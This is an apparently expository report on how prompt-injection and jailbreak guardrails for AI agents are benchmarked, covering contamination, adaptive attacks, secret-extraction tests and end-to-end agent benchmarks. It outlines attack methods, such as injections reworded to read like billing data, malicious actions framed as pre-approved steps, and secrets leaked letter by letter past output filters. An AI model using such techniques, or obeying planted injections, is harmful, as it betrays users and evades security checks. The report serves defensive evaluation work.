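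*GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's second detector had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on JailbreakBench prompts. The paper takes this as evidence of memorisation, but the detector may have scored zero because it was built to detect prompt injection, whereas JailbreakBench consists largely of direct requests for harmful material. Fomin found that it also caught none of the plain harmful requests in a different collection.

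Few guardrail makers have measured contamination directly. Oblakov and colleagues searched their training data for prompts from the benchmarks they had used, and found that 21.3% of the Aegis test prompts overlapped with it. Removing the 199 exact matches changed the guardrail's F1 on Aegis from 82.29% to 82.30%. A much stricter filter, which removed a fifth of the prompts, lowered it to 80.9%. On most other benchmarks the changes were also small. However, the search could not detect translated prompts, and the results cover only one guardrail, audited by its own makers.

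The same guardrail did far worse on unfamiliar material. Oblakov and colleagues set aside a small test set before development began and used it only once, on the finished model. The guardrail wrongly flagged 56% of the harmless chatbot replies in that set, compared with 4% and 19% in two sets they had consulted during development. The set-aside replies were role-play continuations of jailbreak attempts, a style the guardrail apparently handled badly.

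A better test of contamination would hold the difficulty constant. *CleanScore* (2026) proposes comparing a model's accuracy on public questions and on independently written versions that require the same answer and reasoning. For guardrails, testers could rewrite each public attack without changing its goal or disguise. A small gap between the two scores would rule out only an advantage from having seen the exact wording, because the model might have learned something more general from the leaked items.

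Young concedes that his results cannot prove contamination. Outsiders can't determine whether Qwen3Guard's training data was contaminated either, because its technical report describes 1.19 million training examples without listing the public datasets among them. Its score most likely fell because of some mixture of harder prompts, disputable labels and familiarity with public datasets. Any of these is a reason for buyers not to expect 91% in practice.

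### What is lost when datasets are converted

Many public datasets were made to test language models or agents, and the tester can check whether an attack changed what the system did. A guardrail test needs labelled examples instead. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* describes how Mozilla.ai researchers converted two of these public datasets into labelled examples.

One source was *BIPIA*, which contains injections hidden in emails, tables and other documents. The researchers used only the emails and tables, because the parts for question answering and summarising were difficult to generate. Their version of *BIPIA* contained only attacks, so they added 11,248 harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, a general moderation dataset. A guardrail could therefore do well partly by distinguishing emails and tables from ordinary prompts.

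The detector PIGuard scored highest, with an F1 of 86% on emails and 91% on tables. Its published precision and detection rate imply that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts in both tests. It caught a slightly smaller share of attacks in the tables than in the emails, but its F1 was higher on tables because that test had twice as many attacks and the same harmless prompts.

The comparison lacks harmless emails and tables. Fomin reports that one language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, caught 93% of indirect injections and flagged 19% of harmless prompts overall, but flagged 91% of the harmless emails in *BIPIA*. The bank's assistant reads customers' letters, so a test with many harmless chat prompts could hide how often a security tool would wrongly flag those letters.

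The other dataset, HammerBench, records the software functions that an agent chose to call. It distinguishes several kinds of mistake, but Mozilla.ai's researchers labelled them all "malfunction" and used only single-turn examples. A pass-or-fail label can't show whether a guardrail misses trivial errors or serious ones. It can also hide inconsistent verdicts. FlowJudge, a model that grades other models' work, had an F1 of 50% in each of three runs, but its verdicts on individual calls agreed only modestly between runs (about 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

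### Languages, images and conversations

PINT and Young's test are entirely in English. A guardrail's score in one language doesn't reliably predict its score in another, which can be higher or lower. Oblakov and colleagues ran guardrails on the same 4,417 attacks in English and Russian. Llama Guard 4 caught 66% in English and 53% in Russian, while Qwen3Guard-8B caught 83% and 90%. Translation is the usual way to cover more languages, and Qwen3Guard's makers used it to extend their training data to 15 more. But translated prompts won't contain tricks specific to the new language, such as typing Russian words on an English keyboard layout.

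Attacks hidden in images are another gap. An agent that browses the web may work from screenshots, and an attacker can put instructions in the image. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for this kind of agent, trained on artificial web pages because its developers found real ones hard to collect and control at scale. Artificial pages let them vary the topic and design, but a good score on them would still need checking against real websites.

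Most of these tests also judge one message at a time, but an attacker can rephrase a refused request or build up to it gradually. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 commercial language models on single prompts and on attacks spread over several turns. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that models need protection.

| Model | Attack success rate, single prompts | Attack success rate, multi-turn |
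|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Nova 2 Lite looks weaker than Gemini 3 Pro on single prompts and far stronger in conversation. All three Amazon models did better in conversation than on single prompts, so conversations aren't always more dangerous. The two tests covered different categories, so some of the change may come from the subject matter. Cisco chose the prompts partly for their high success rates. It tested the models without guardrails or other product safeguards, so the results can't rank guardrails, but they do show that a single-turn ranking may not hold when the attacker continues the conversation.

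### Publishing the items or hiding them

Publishing a test set lets other people find its mistakes. Readers can see the doubtful labels in Young's test only because the paper prints examples. Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check how many of the other labels are doubtful. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing test items, and the responses to each one, wherever possible. Developers could then filter the test items out of their training data, though less careful developers could also train on them more easily.

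Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* claims that developers have overfitted to every public prompt injection benchmark so much that the scores mean little. This claim favors Lakera, which has a private benchmark, and is stronger than the evidence from contamination audits supports. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, from another vendor, argues that public benchmarks remain essential for transparency and wider access.

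Keeping test items secret gives whoever holds them power over who can report a score. Director-AI, a small software project, has prepared its product for PINT, but its *PINT Replication Packet* claims no score because the project doesn't have the official data. Secrecy also doesn't stop developers from testing many versions privately and publishing only the flattering results, as *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out.

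Hidden items can also leak during the test. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that a tester who uses a company's online service sends it every prompt in readable form. Contracts and promises not to keep logs help, but the tester has to trust the company to honour them. The same is true of any guardrail that runs on its vendor's servers.

One compromise is to hide only part of the test. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, keeps its scored questions private and publishes its method, its results and some sample questions. Readers can judge what the questions are like, but they can't check the scored ones. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists another option, which is to publish the items without their labels. This would probably do little to protect an attack-detection test, because a vendor could label most of the attacks itself.

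Another compromise is to keep replacing the items. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes testing all models at the same time on the same secret items, then discarding those items. This would limit the damage from a leak, but scores from different rounds would not be directly comparable unless testers reran some older products. It would also be expensive if people had to write and label every new attack. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recommends publishing the procedure for generating items, which stays useful after a particular set has leaked. A vendor could still train on the output of that procedure, and its product might then recognise little beyond the generator's style.

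Auditors could also examine hidden tests without making them public. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that runs the test inside secure hardware, so that the auditor doesn't see the model and the model's owner doesn't see the test. The hardware produces a signed record of what ran. The developers built a working prototype with Llama 3.1. *Double Blind Evals* describes an earlier pilot that involved Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute but used only five test items and GPT-2, a model from 2019.

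Such a record can prove that a test produced a given score, but not that the test was good. An independent reviewer still has to read the hidden items and decide, for example, whether a question about household chemicals should count as an attack.

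## Testing against attackers who adapt

A static test uses the same preselected attacks against every product, even when the test set is secret. But a real attacker whose message fails can reword it and try again. An adaptive test imitates this by revising the attacks in response to the defence. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal despite the defence.

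Static tests can overstate security because a defence may recognise the wording of known attacks but miss the same attacks when they are reworded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

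The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap in an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one, written for that model, worked 81%. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog*, the testers developed the new attacks on one set of user tasks and measured them on another. The increase therefore doesn't come from tailoring attacks to the tasks used for scoring.

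### The test loop

An adaptive test needs a goal, such as getting an agent to send money to the attacker, and a way to check whether the attack achieved it. The attacker, a person or a language model, tries an attack, observes the response and revises the attack until one succeeds or the budget runs out. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, restores the simulated pages, files and messages to the same state before each attempt, so a failed attempt can't affect the next one.

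Testers also have to decide what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacker each detector's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely have. Other testers tell the attacker only whether the attack worked.

### Ten defences under adaptive attack

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences in AgentDojo's simulated banking, travel and workplace-messaging applications. For each target, a language model reviewed the earlier attempts and wrote a new injection, up to six times. Its only feedback was how many times each attempt had succeeded. Each injection had to work on agents handling different requests, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user would ask.

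The defences fall into three classes. Prompt-level defences leave outside text in place but mark it or remind the model not to follow instructions in it. Filters remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. System-level defences restrict what the agent can do. The results below are for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Class | Attack success, static | Attack success, adaptive | Tasks completed when not attacked |
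|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt-level | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt-level | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | System-level | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
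| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System-level | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard stopped every static attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill that an attacker had altered. PIGuard removed most of the static injection because it read like a set of commands. The adaptive injection read like ordinary billing information, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

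System-level defences resisted adaptive attacks best. ROPE, for example, blocks a sensitive action if a key detail, such as the account to be paid, came from untrusted content instead of the user. Rewording the injection doesn't change where that detail came from. Four of the six researchers behind AutoDojo also developed ROPE, so ROPE's result needs independent confirmation. But the other three system-level defences also kept the success rate of adaptive attacks below 8%.

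This protection can make agents less useful. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defence. Progent reduced usefulness only slightly in these applications, but agents using it completed fewer than 7% of tasks on AgentDyn, a second, more open-ended benchmark. ROPE preserved most of the agents' usefulness on both.

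Adaptive attacks got past the filters most often when users made vague requests. PIGuard missed 17.3% of attacks when users specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when they left the action itself to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 attack cases built on four user tasks, but the other filters show the same pattern. The bank's customers will often make requests that depend on what an uploaded document says.

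Any defence can look effective when tested on a model that already resists the attack. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no defence, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time. A vendor that tested its guardrail on that model could report near-perfect protection even if the guardrail did nothing. Vendors therefore have to report the attack's success rate both with and without the defence.

AutoDojo's adaptive rates are also not upper limits. In five rows of the table, the adaptive rate is lower than the static one, because the attacker had to produce a new injection even where an old one worked better. A real attacker could use either. Allowing twelve rounds instead of six raised the success rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%. Showing the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure lowered it to 23.4%, because the model then wrote injections that passed the filter but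 no longer worked on the agent. Ma and colleagues ran each test once, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

Other tests give different figures for PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues reached a 71% attack success rate with a stronger attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive attack success rates of up to 50.0% for a group of defences, including PIGuard, that do well on static tests. These studies used different models and attackers, so PIGuard has no single adaptive score that a buyer could compare with a competitor's.

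### Why one output filter never leaked

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated attacker could extract three secrets from a chatbot's hidden instructions. Both the chatbot and the attacker ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study covered more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, one with no defence.

The two configurations with an output filter were the only ones that never leaked. The filter is ordinary application code, separate from the model, that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Each round consisted of ten attacks. Of the defences tested alone, input screening was the first to leak severely, in round 39. The one that lasted longest repeated the security rules at the start and end of the instructions, and it failed in round 277. A short test would have made it look almost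 secure, because in its first 25 rounds it leaked only minor fragments, in 0.4% of attacks.

Combining all the defences except the output filter worked fairly well, allowing 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, all minor. Several weak defences together can therefore limit the damage even if they can't prevent every leak.

The paper reports no leaks through the output filter in 15,000 attacks, although it also describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. A bigger problem is that the filter and the scorer both check for leaks by matching text in much the same way, so the filter would normally have blocked any leak the scorer could recognise. Both could have missed a secret that the chatbot spelled out letter by letter or put into code, a weakness that Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The perfect score shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies of the secrets, but it does not rule out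 leaks in other forms.

The result applies when the protected information is a known string, such as a password. A bank could similarly check replies for account numbers that don't belong to the customer. But a filter on replies can't stop an agent from making a fraudulent payment, and text matching won't catch a confidential letter that the model has paraphrased. The test also measured only leaks, so it doesn't show how many legitimate replies the filter would block. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tests of AI systems, and the paper recommends the company. Their advice to keep secrets out of prompts is still sound, because a model can't reveal a password it never receives.

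### A defence outside the model

Progent checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules and blocks any that the rules don't allow. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can update them during a task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on that model that presents a malicious action as a routine step the user had already approved.

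| Application | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Averaged over three runs, the adaptive attack did no better overall than the static one, but Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attack may have been weak. Disguising the action as routine may have made the agent less likely to carry it out. They also used a single hand-written attack template, which is a much easier test than a search that keeps revising failed attempts.

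The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model against which every attack in the office application failed, even without Progent. Excluding that application, the average attack success rate is about 39% with no defence, 6% for the static attack on Progent and 4% for the adaptive one. The three runs repeated the same tasks, so they don't enlarge the sample. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under static attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

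Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle, but they claim only that their result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat. Ma and colleagues' test supports them to some extent. Their search revised its attacks repeatedly and still reached a success rate of only 7.7% against Progent on GPT-4o-mini. However, they developed those attacks against a cheaper rule-writing model than the one used for scoring, so an attacker who could practise on the real system might do better.

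### Why the number of attempts matters

The formula for false alarms in long documents also applies to repeated attacks. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a guardrail, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and about a 63% chance in 100 (1 − 0.99^100). A vendor could truthfully report 1%, 10% or 63% for the same product. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

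The formula is a poor substitute for measurement because some targets are much harder than others. When CAISI ran five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% after the first attempt to 80% after 25. With a 57% chance on every attempt, practically all of the attacks would have succeeded at least once. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, show the same effect in tests of coding agents.

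| Attempts | Attack success, measured | Attack success, if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The formula can also be too optimistic, because an adaptive attacker learns from failures. The defences in Deep and colleagues' test mostly leaked little or nothing for many rounds and then failed suddenly. Dividing 3 by the number of trials to get an upper limit doesn't work for adaptive tests either, because it assumes that every trial has the same chance of success.

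How many attempts a test should allow an attacker depends on the application. An attacker who can email thousands of people whose assistants read their mail has thousands of attempts. A bank customer typing attacks into a chat window may get only a few before the bank suspends the account, if someone acts on the alarms.

### Cost, repeatability and fairness

Adaptive tests have serious drawbacks for comparing products. They are expensive, and Nasr and colleagues' human testing alone involved a competition with more than 500 participants. The tests are also hard to repeat because many developers keep their automated attackers private to prevent misuse.

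The tests can also be unfair, since one product may face a better attack than another. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, and they warn that the resulting scores are not necessarily comparable. Sometimes the attacker doesn't work. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a defence, describes an automated attacker that never got enough feedback to improve, and does not treat this failure as evidence of security. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that models with safety training can refuse to write injections. A careless tester could mistake this refusal for a strong guardrail. Running the same attacker on an undefended application first would expose the problem.

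Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) show in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that a model can get a perfect score against weaker attackers and still be vulnerable to a stronger one. The attackers were teams of AI agents that shared notes and tried to make the target model, Gemini 4 Argon, perform an action unrelated to the user's request. The target had no external guardrail. Teams running on three weaker Gemini models failed in all 100 scenarios within 150 queries each. A team running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% with the full budget of 320.

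Fixed budgets remove some of the unfairness, because every product can face the same attacker with the same feedback and number of attempts. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) uses automated attackers in this way to put similar pressure on each defence, though it notes that they may have their own biases. But a fixed budget can favour one kind of attack. PISmith, a rival attacker that needs training, performed substantially better when Ma and colleagues gave it its usual training budget instead of AutoDojo's smaller one.

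The same number of attempts can also require very different amounts of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of jailbreak on the same model, with ten attempts each. One disguises the request with ready-made templates, and the other uses the model's internal workings to calculate changes to the request. The templates succeeded 90% of the time and the calculated attack 54%. Reaching a 50% success rate took about 26 trillion arithmetic operations with the templates and 504 trillion with the calculated attack.

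Nasr and colleagues object to limiting the attacker's computing power, because a defence that fails after a day of computation on a cluster of processors isn't really secure. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that real attackers won't spend more than a target is worth. A vendor that claims its product can't be bypassed should face a test with no limit on computing power. For a bank choosing between two guardrails that both fail eventually, it is more useful to attack each with the same computing budget.

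Shared tools make the tests easier to repeat. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) offers a platform for running the same attacks on different defences, and Ma and colleagues have released AutoDojo. PromptSecurity, the platform described in *SoK*, treats attack budgets, detector thresholds and scoring rules as part of each result. A publicly available attack tool can still be too weak to reveal much. Prompt Siren, an open-source attack tool, beat Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences in only 2 of 80 scenarios, while Kurakin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 6 with at most 25 queries per scenario. Vendors can also train their products to resist whichever tool becomes standard, so testers will need to keep adding new attackers.

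Testers can also report what a successful attack costs. *TRACE* (2026) divides the attacker's average spending per target by the success rate, then compares the result with the same figure for an undefended model. If an attacker spends an average of $2 per target and succeeds against 10% of them, each success costs $20. If attacks on the undefended model cost an average of $1 per target and succeed half the time, each success costs $2, so the defence makes a successful attack ten times as expensive. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) similarly estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak.

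*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead adjusts the success rate by giving slower attacks less credit. However, a success that uses the entire budget still scores 0.8, compared with 1 for an immediate success, so the adjusted score can't show that one product takes ten times as much effort to attack as another.

Cost figures go out of date as attackers get better models. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks of up to 150 queries in 73% of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios when the attacker ran on the same model, but in only 34% when the attacker ran on Gemini 4 Argon. A published cost or success rate therefore needs a date and the name of the attacking model.

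## Testing tools inside working applications

An end-to-end test runs the whole application with the guardrail in place and checks what the agent did. This measures effects that the guardrail's accuracy on separate messages doesn't show. The agent may ignore an injection that the guardrail missed, in which case the mistake does no harm. Or the guardrail may catch an injection but discard the document that contained it, so the agent can't finish the user's task.

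### A legitimate task and a planted attack

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out the usual design in *AgentDojo*. In one of its banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent has 11 tools, including one that reads files and one that sends money. The tester plants an injection in data that a tool will return, aiming to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker. After the agent finishes, two pieces of ordinary code check the simulated bank's records, one for whether the agent paid the bill correctly and the other for whether the attacker got any money.

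Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same application. The banking application has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 attack cases. The first version of the benchmark had 629 cases in total. Hofer and colleagues report that it now has more than 900.

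The test produces three figures: the share of tasks completed without an attack (the utility), the share completed correctly under attack, and the attack success rate. The attack success rate is meaningless without the other two, since an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too.

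In the same tests, ProtectAI's detector greatly reduced utility because it stopped the agent whenever it flagged a tool's output, and its false alarms prevented many legitimate tasks. A simpler defence, Tool Filter, made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside data. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but it can't help when the user's task, such as paying a bill, needs the same tools as the attack. That was true in 17% of cases.

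Governments have since adopted the benchmark. UK AISI's *AgentDojo*, a guide to the British AI Security Institute's version, notes that the institute's American counterpart extended the benchmark for a joint exercise. The American dataset, *agentdojo inspect*, adds attacks that steal data in bulk or try to run malicious code.

### Instructions the agent needs to follow

Most AgentDojo tasks are predictable. According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. The data also contains few helpful instructions, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction that doesn't come from the user.

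Such a defence would fail in many real applications. In one of AgentDyn's banking scenarios, a payment of more than $500 triggers a message that the bank has emailed the user a one-time password. The agent must open the mailbox to finish the payment, although the user never mentioned email. AgentDyn has 60 tasks of this kind in shopping, software development and daily life. They take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The results below are for agents running on GPT-4o.

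| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

The last four are system-level defences, and all block too much. CaMeL writes a fixed program from the user's request and can't adapt when the task changes. Tool Filter withholds tools that seem irrelevant at the start, which could include the mailbox. Progent keeps updating the agent's permissions, but with an average of 33 tools, its mistakes accumulate until the agent can do almost nothing useful. DRIFT can revise its plan, so it preserves more utility, but it still loses nearly half.

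PIGuard and ProtectAI fail for a different reason. They misclassify helpful instructions as injections. Prompt Guard 2 seems harmless when there is no attack, but during one it discards the tool's entire output, including whatever the agent needed, and the completion rate falls by two-thirds. An attacker who can't take over the agent can therefore still stop it from working. In the bank's assistant, Prompt Guard 2 could discard a customer's whole letter because of one suspicious sentence.

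These figures have wide margins of error, about 13 percentage points either side of the undefended agent's 53.3%. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, though a real bank could require them to. They concede that their attacks are weak against the newest models. Hao Li, the lead researcher, also led the development of PIGuard and DRIFT, so DRIFT's advantage over the other system-level defences needs independent verification.

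A tool's utility in one application may be a poor guide to its utility in another. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's developers, who found that agents using it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for undefended agents. That test used a stronger model, but no model in AgentDyn's main comparison completed any tasks with CaMeL.

### Building security tests from existing agent tests

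Simulated applications take a lot of work to build by hand, and they soon fall behind what agents can do. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a toolkit that adds attacks to benchmarks designed only to measure whether agents complete their tasks. The toolkit first records an agent doing a task normally. A language model then looks for text the agent read that an outsider could have written, and proposes a goal for the attacker. Another model writes an injection and revises it for up to 12 rounds. Finally, the agent repeats the whole task in the original environment with the injection in place.

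The toolkit also needs a definition of an attack. A company is entitled to state the amount on its own bill, so a bill with a higher amount is not an injection, even if the amount is wrong, but an unrelated email that changes the amount is an injection. By the same rule, a payslip that overstates a bank customer's salary is ordinary fraud, which a guardrail can't be expected to catch. A payslip containing a message to the assistant that the bank has already approved a loan is an injection, because the customer has no authority to approve loans.

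Wang and colleagues produced 183 attacks from three benchmarks. AppWorld simulates a personal assistant with nine consumer apps, VitaBench simulates customer service, and Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks. The table shows results for the first two, with agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The utility scores come from runs without an attack and give partial credit for unfinished tasks.

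| Defence | AppWorld attack success | AppWorld utility | VitaBench attack success | VitaBench utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 45.9% | 96.0% |
| Sandwiching | 20.8% | 73.6% | 24.7% | 88.8% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% | 20.0% | 92.6% |
| DataSentinel | 41.7% | 77.1% | 43.5% | 92.5% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% | 78.0% | 43.5% | 90.5% |
| MELON | 35.4% | 65.1% | 25.9% | 88.5% |
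| DRIFT | 22.9% | 70.5% | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% | not compatible | not compatible |

No defence combined good security with good utility. Spotlighting, which only marks outside text as data, offered the best compromise on these two benchmarks, but at least a fifth of the attacks still succeeded. On Terminal-Bench it only reduced the attack success rate from 44.4% to 37.8%, and it also did little in Ma and colleagues' adaptive test. The AppWorld comparison used only 48 attacks and a single run, so gaps of a few points between defences are not meaningful.

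CaMeL's perfect security score is misleading. In 28 of the 48 AppWorld attacks, the agent never reached the point where the injection had been placed, and on Terminal-Bench it never reached an injection point at all. Even when the agent did reach one, the test software sometimes passed CaMeL a copy of the data without the injection. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, has the same problem. Its attack success rate on AppWorld was 2.1%, or one attack in 48, but its agent was so poor at the tasks that it reached only four injections, so the success rate among those was one in four. Wang and colleagues publish both rates, and buyers should ask vendors to do the same.

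On AppWorld, attacks that changed a detail of an action the agent was already going to take succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. A filter may not flag a wrong account number. DRIFT checks the details of each action against a list drawn up in advance, but it skips any detail the agent has to look up during the task, such as the account number on an uploaded bill.

### Repeated checks and layered filters

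Suppose a guardrail checks every call an agent makes to another program and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, a task with 50 calls has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of running without interruption. For 95% of these tasks to run uninterrupted, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% per call. Some tasks are this long. On AppWorld, Wang and colleagues' agents made an average of 42.5 calls per task, although half the tasks needed 24 or fewer.

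Real errors tend to cluster, as they do in long documents. A guardrail that wrongly flags the wording of one employer's payslips will probably flag all of that employer's payslips. More than 60% of tasks would then run smoothly, but the affected customers' tasks would fail on every retry.

*BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a guard against unauthorised access to web applications, reports that the guard blocked none of 1,732 simulated harmless requests. The actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.22%, which would interrupt about one in ten tasks of 50 calls each.

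Companies often add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. If each filter misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they miss the same attacks, the combined miss rate stays at 10%. In general, the combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed attacks that the second filter also misses. For example, if the second filter misses half of the attacks that the first one misses, 5% of all attacks get through.

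False alarms, however, increase when filters make different mistakes. Two filters that each wrongly stop 1% of harmless calls will together stop 1.99% if their errors are independent, which leaves a task of 50 harmless calls with only a 37% chance of running uninterrupted. If both filters wrongly stop the same calls, the rate stays at 1%. The additional filter that improves security the most is therefore likely to be one that works very differently, but it is also likely to annoy users the most.

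Filters that use different methods can still miss the same attacks. PromptArmor searches text for injections, MELON reruns each step without the user's request to see whether the agent behaves the same way, and DRIFT checks actions against a plan. One of Wang and colleagues' attacks on an email assistant got past all three, although it failed against DataSentinel. Another, on a food-delivery assistant, got past DataSentinel and MELON but failed against PromptArmor and DRIFT. To measure how much two filters' misses overlap, a tester has to run both on the same attacks and count those that get past both. An adaptive attacker will look for those attacks, so a static test probably underestimates how often both filters fail.

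### Delay, cost and breakdowns

A guardrail that can block a message has to finish its check before the application continues. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. It checks each request before the agent receives it and each reply before the customer sees it, so the customer waits for both checks. Uber wanted a delay of less than 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't consistently meet that target because of network and serving delays, so Uber compared models it could run itself.

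| Model | Median delay | Harmless requests approved | Attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |

Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which approved twice as many attacks as Qwen3-VL-30B but was faster and blocked fewer customers. That choice may be sensible for a travel assistant but not for one that can move money. The delays are medians, so half of all checks take longer, and a buyer should also ask about the slowest 1%. Uber's guardrail doesn't inspect an agent's intermediate steps, but one that checked 50 calls in turn at 95 milliseconds each would add nearly five seconds to the task.

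Some defences also make the agent much more expensive to run. In Wang and colleagues' tests, spotlighting increased token use by 9–14%, DRIFT by 41–82% and MELON by about two-thirds, while CaMeL more than doubled it.

A guardrail can also crash or time out, and then either "fail open", letting everything through, or "fail closed", blocking everything. DRIFT denies every action if it can't draw up its initial rules, but lets text through if it can't check that text for injections. The bank might let its assistant's guardrail fail open for questions about opening hours and closed for payments. It should test this by switching the guardrail off and by slowing it down, because attackers may try to make a guardrail time out if it fails open.

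Technical failures can also distort benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues' main attack success rate counts a run that ended in a technical failure as an unsuccessful attack, so a defence that crashed often would look more secure.

### From a public score to a live assistant

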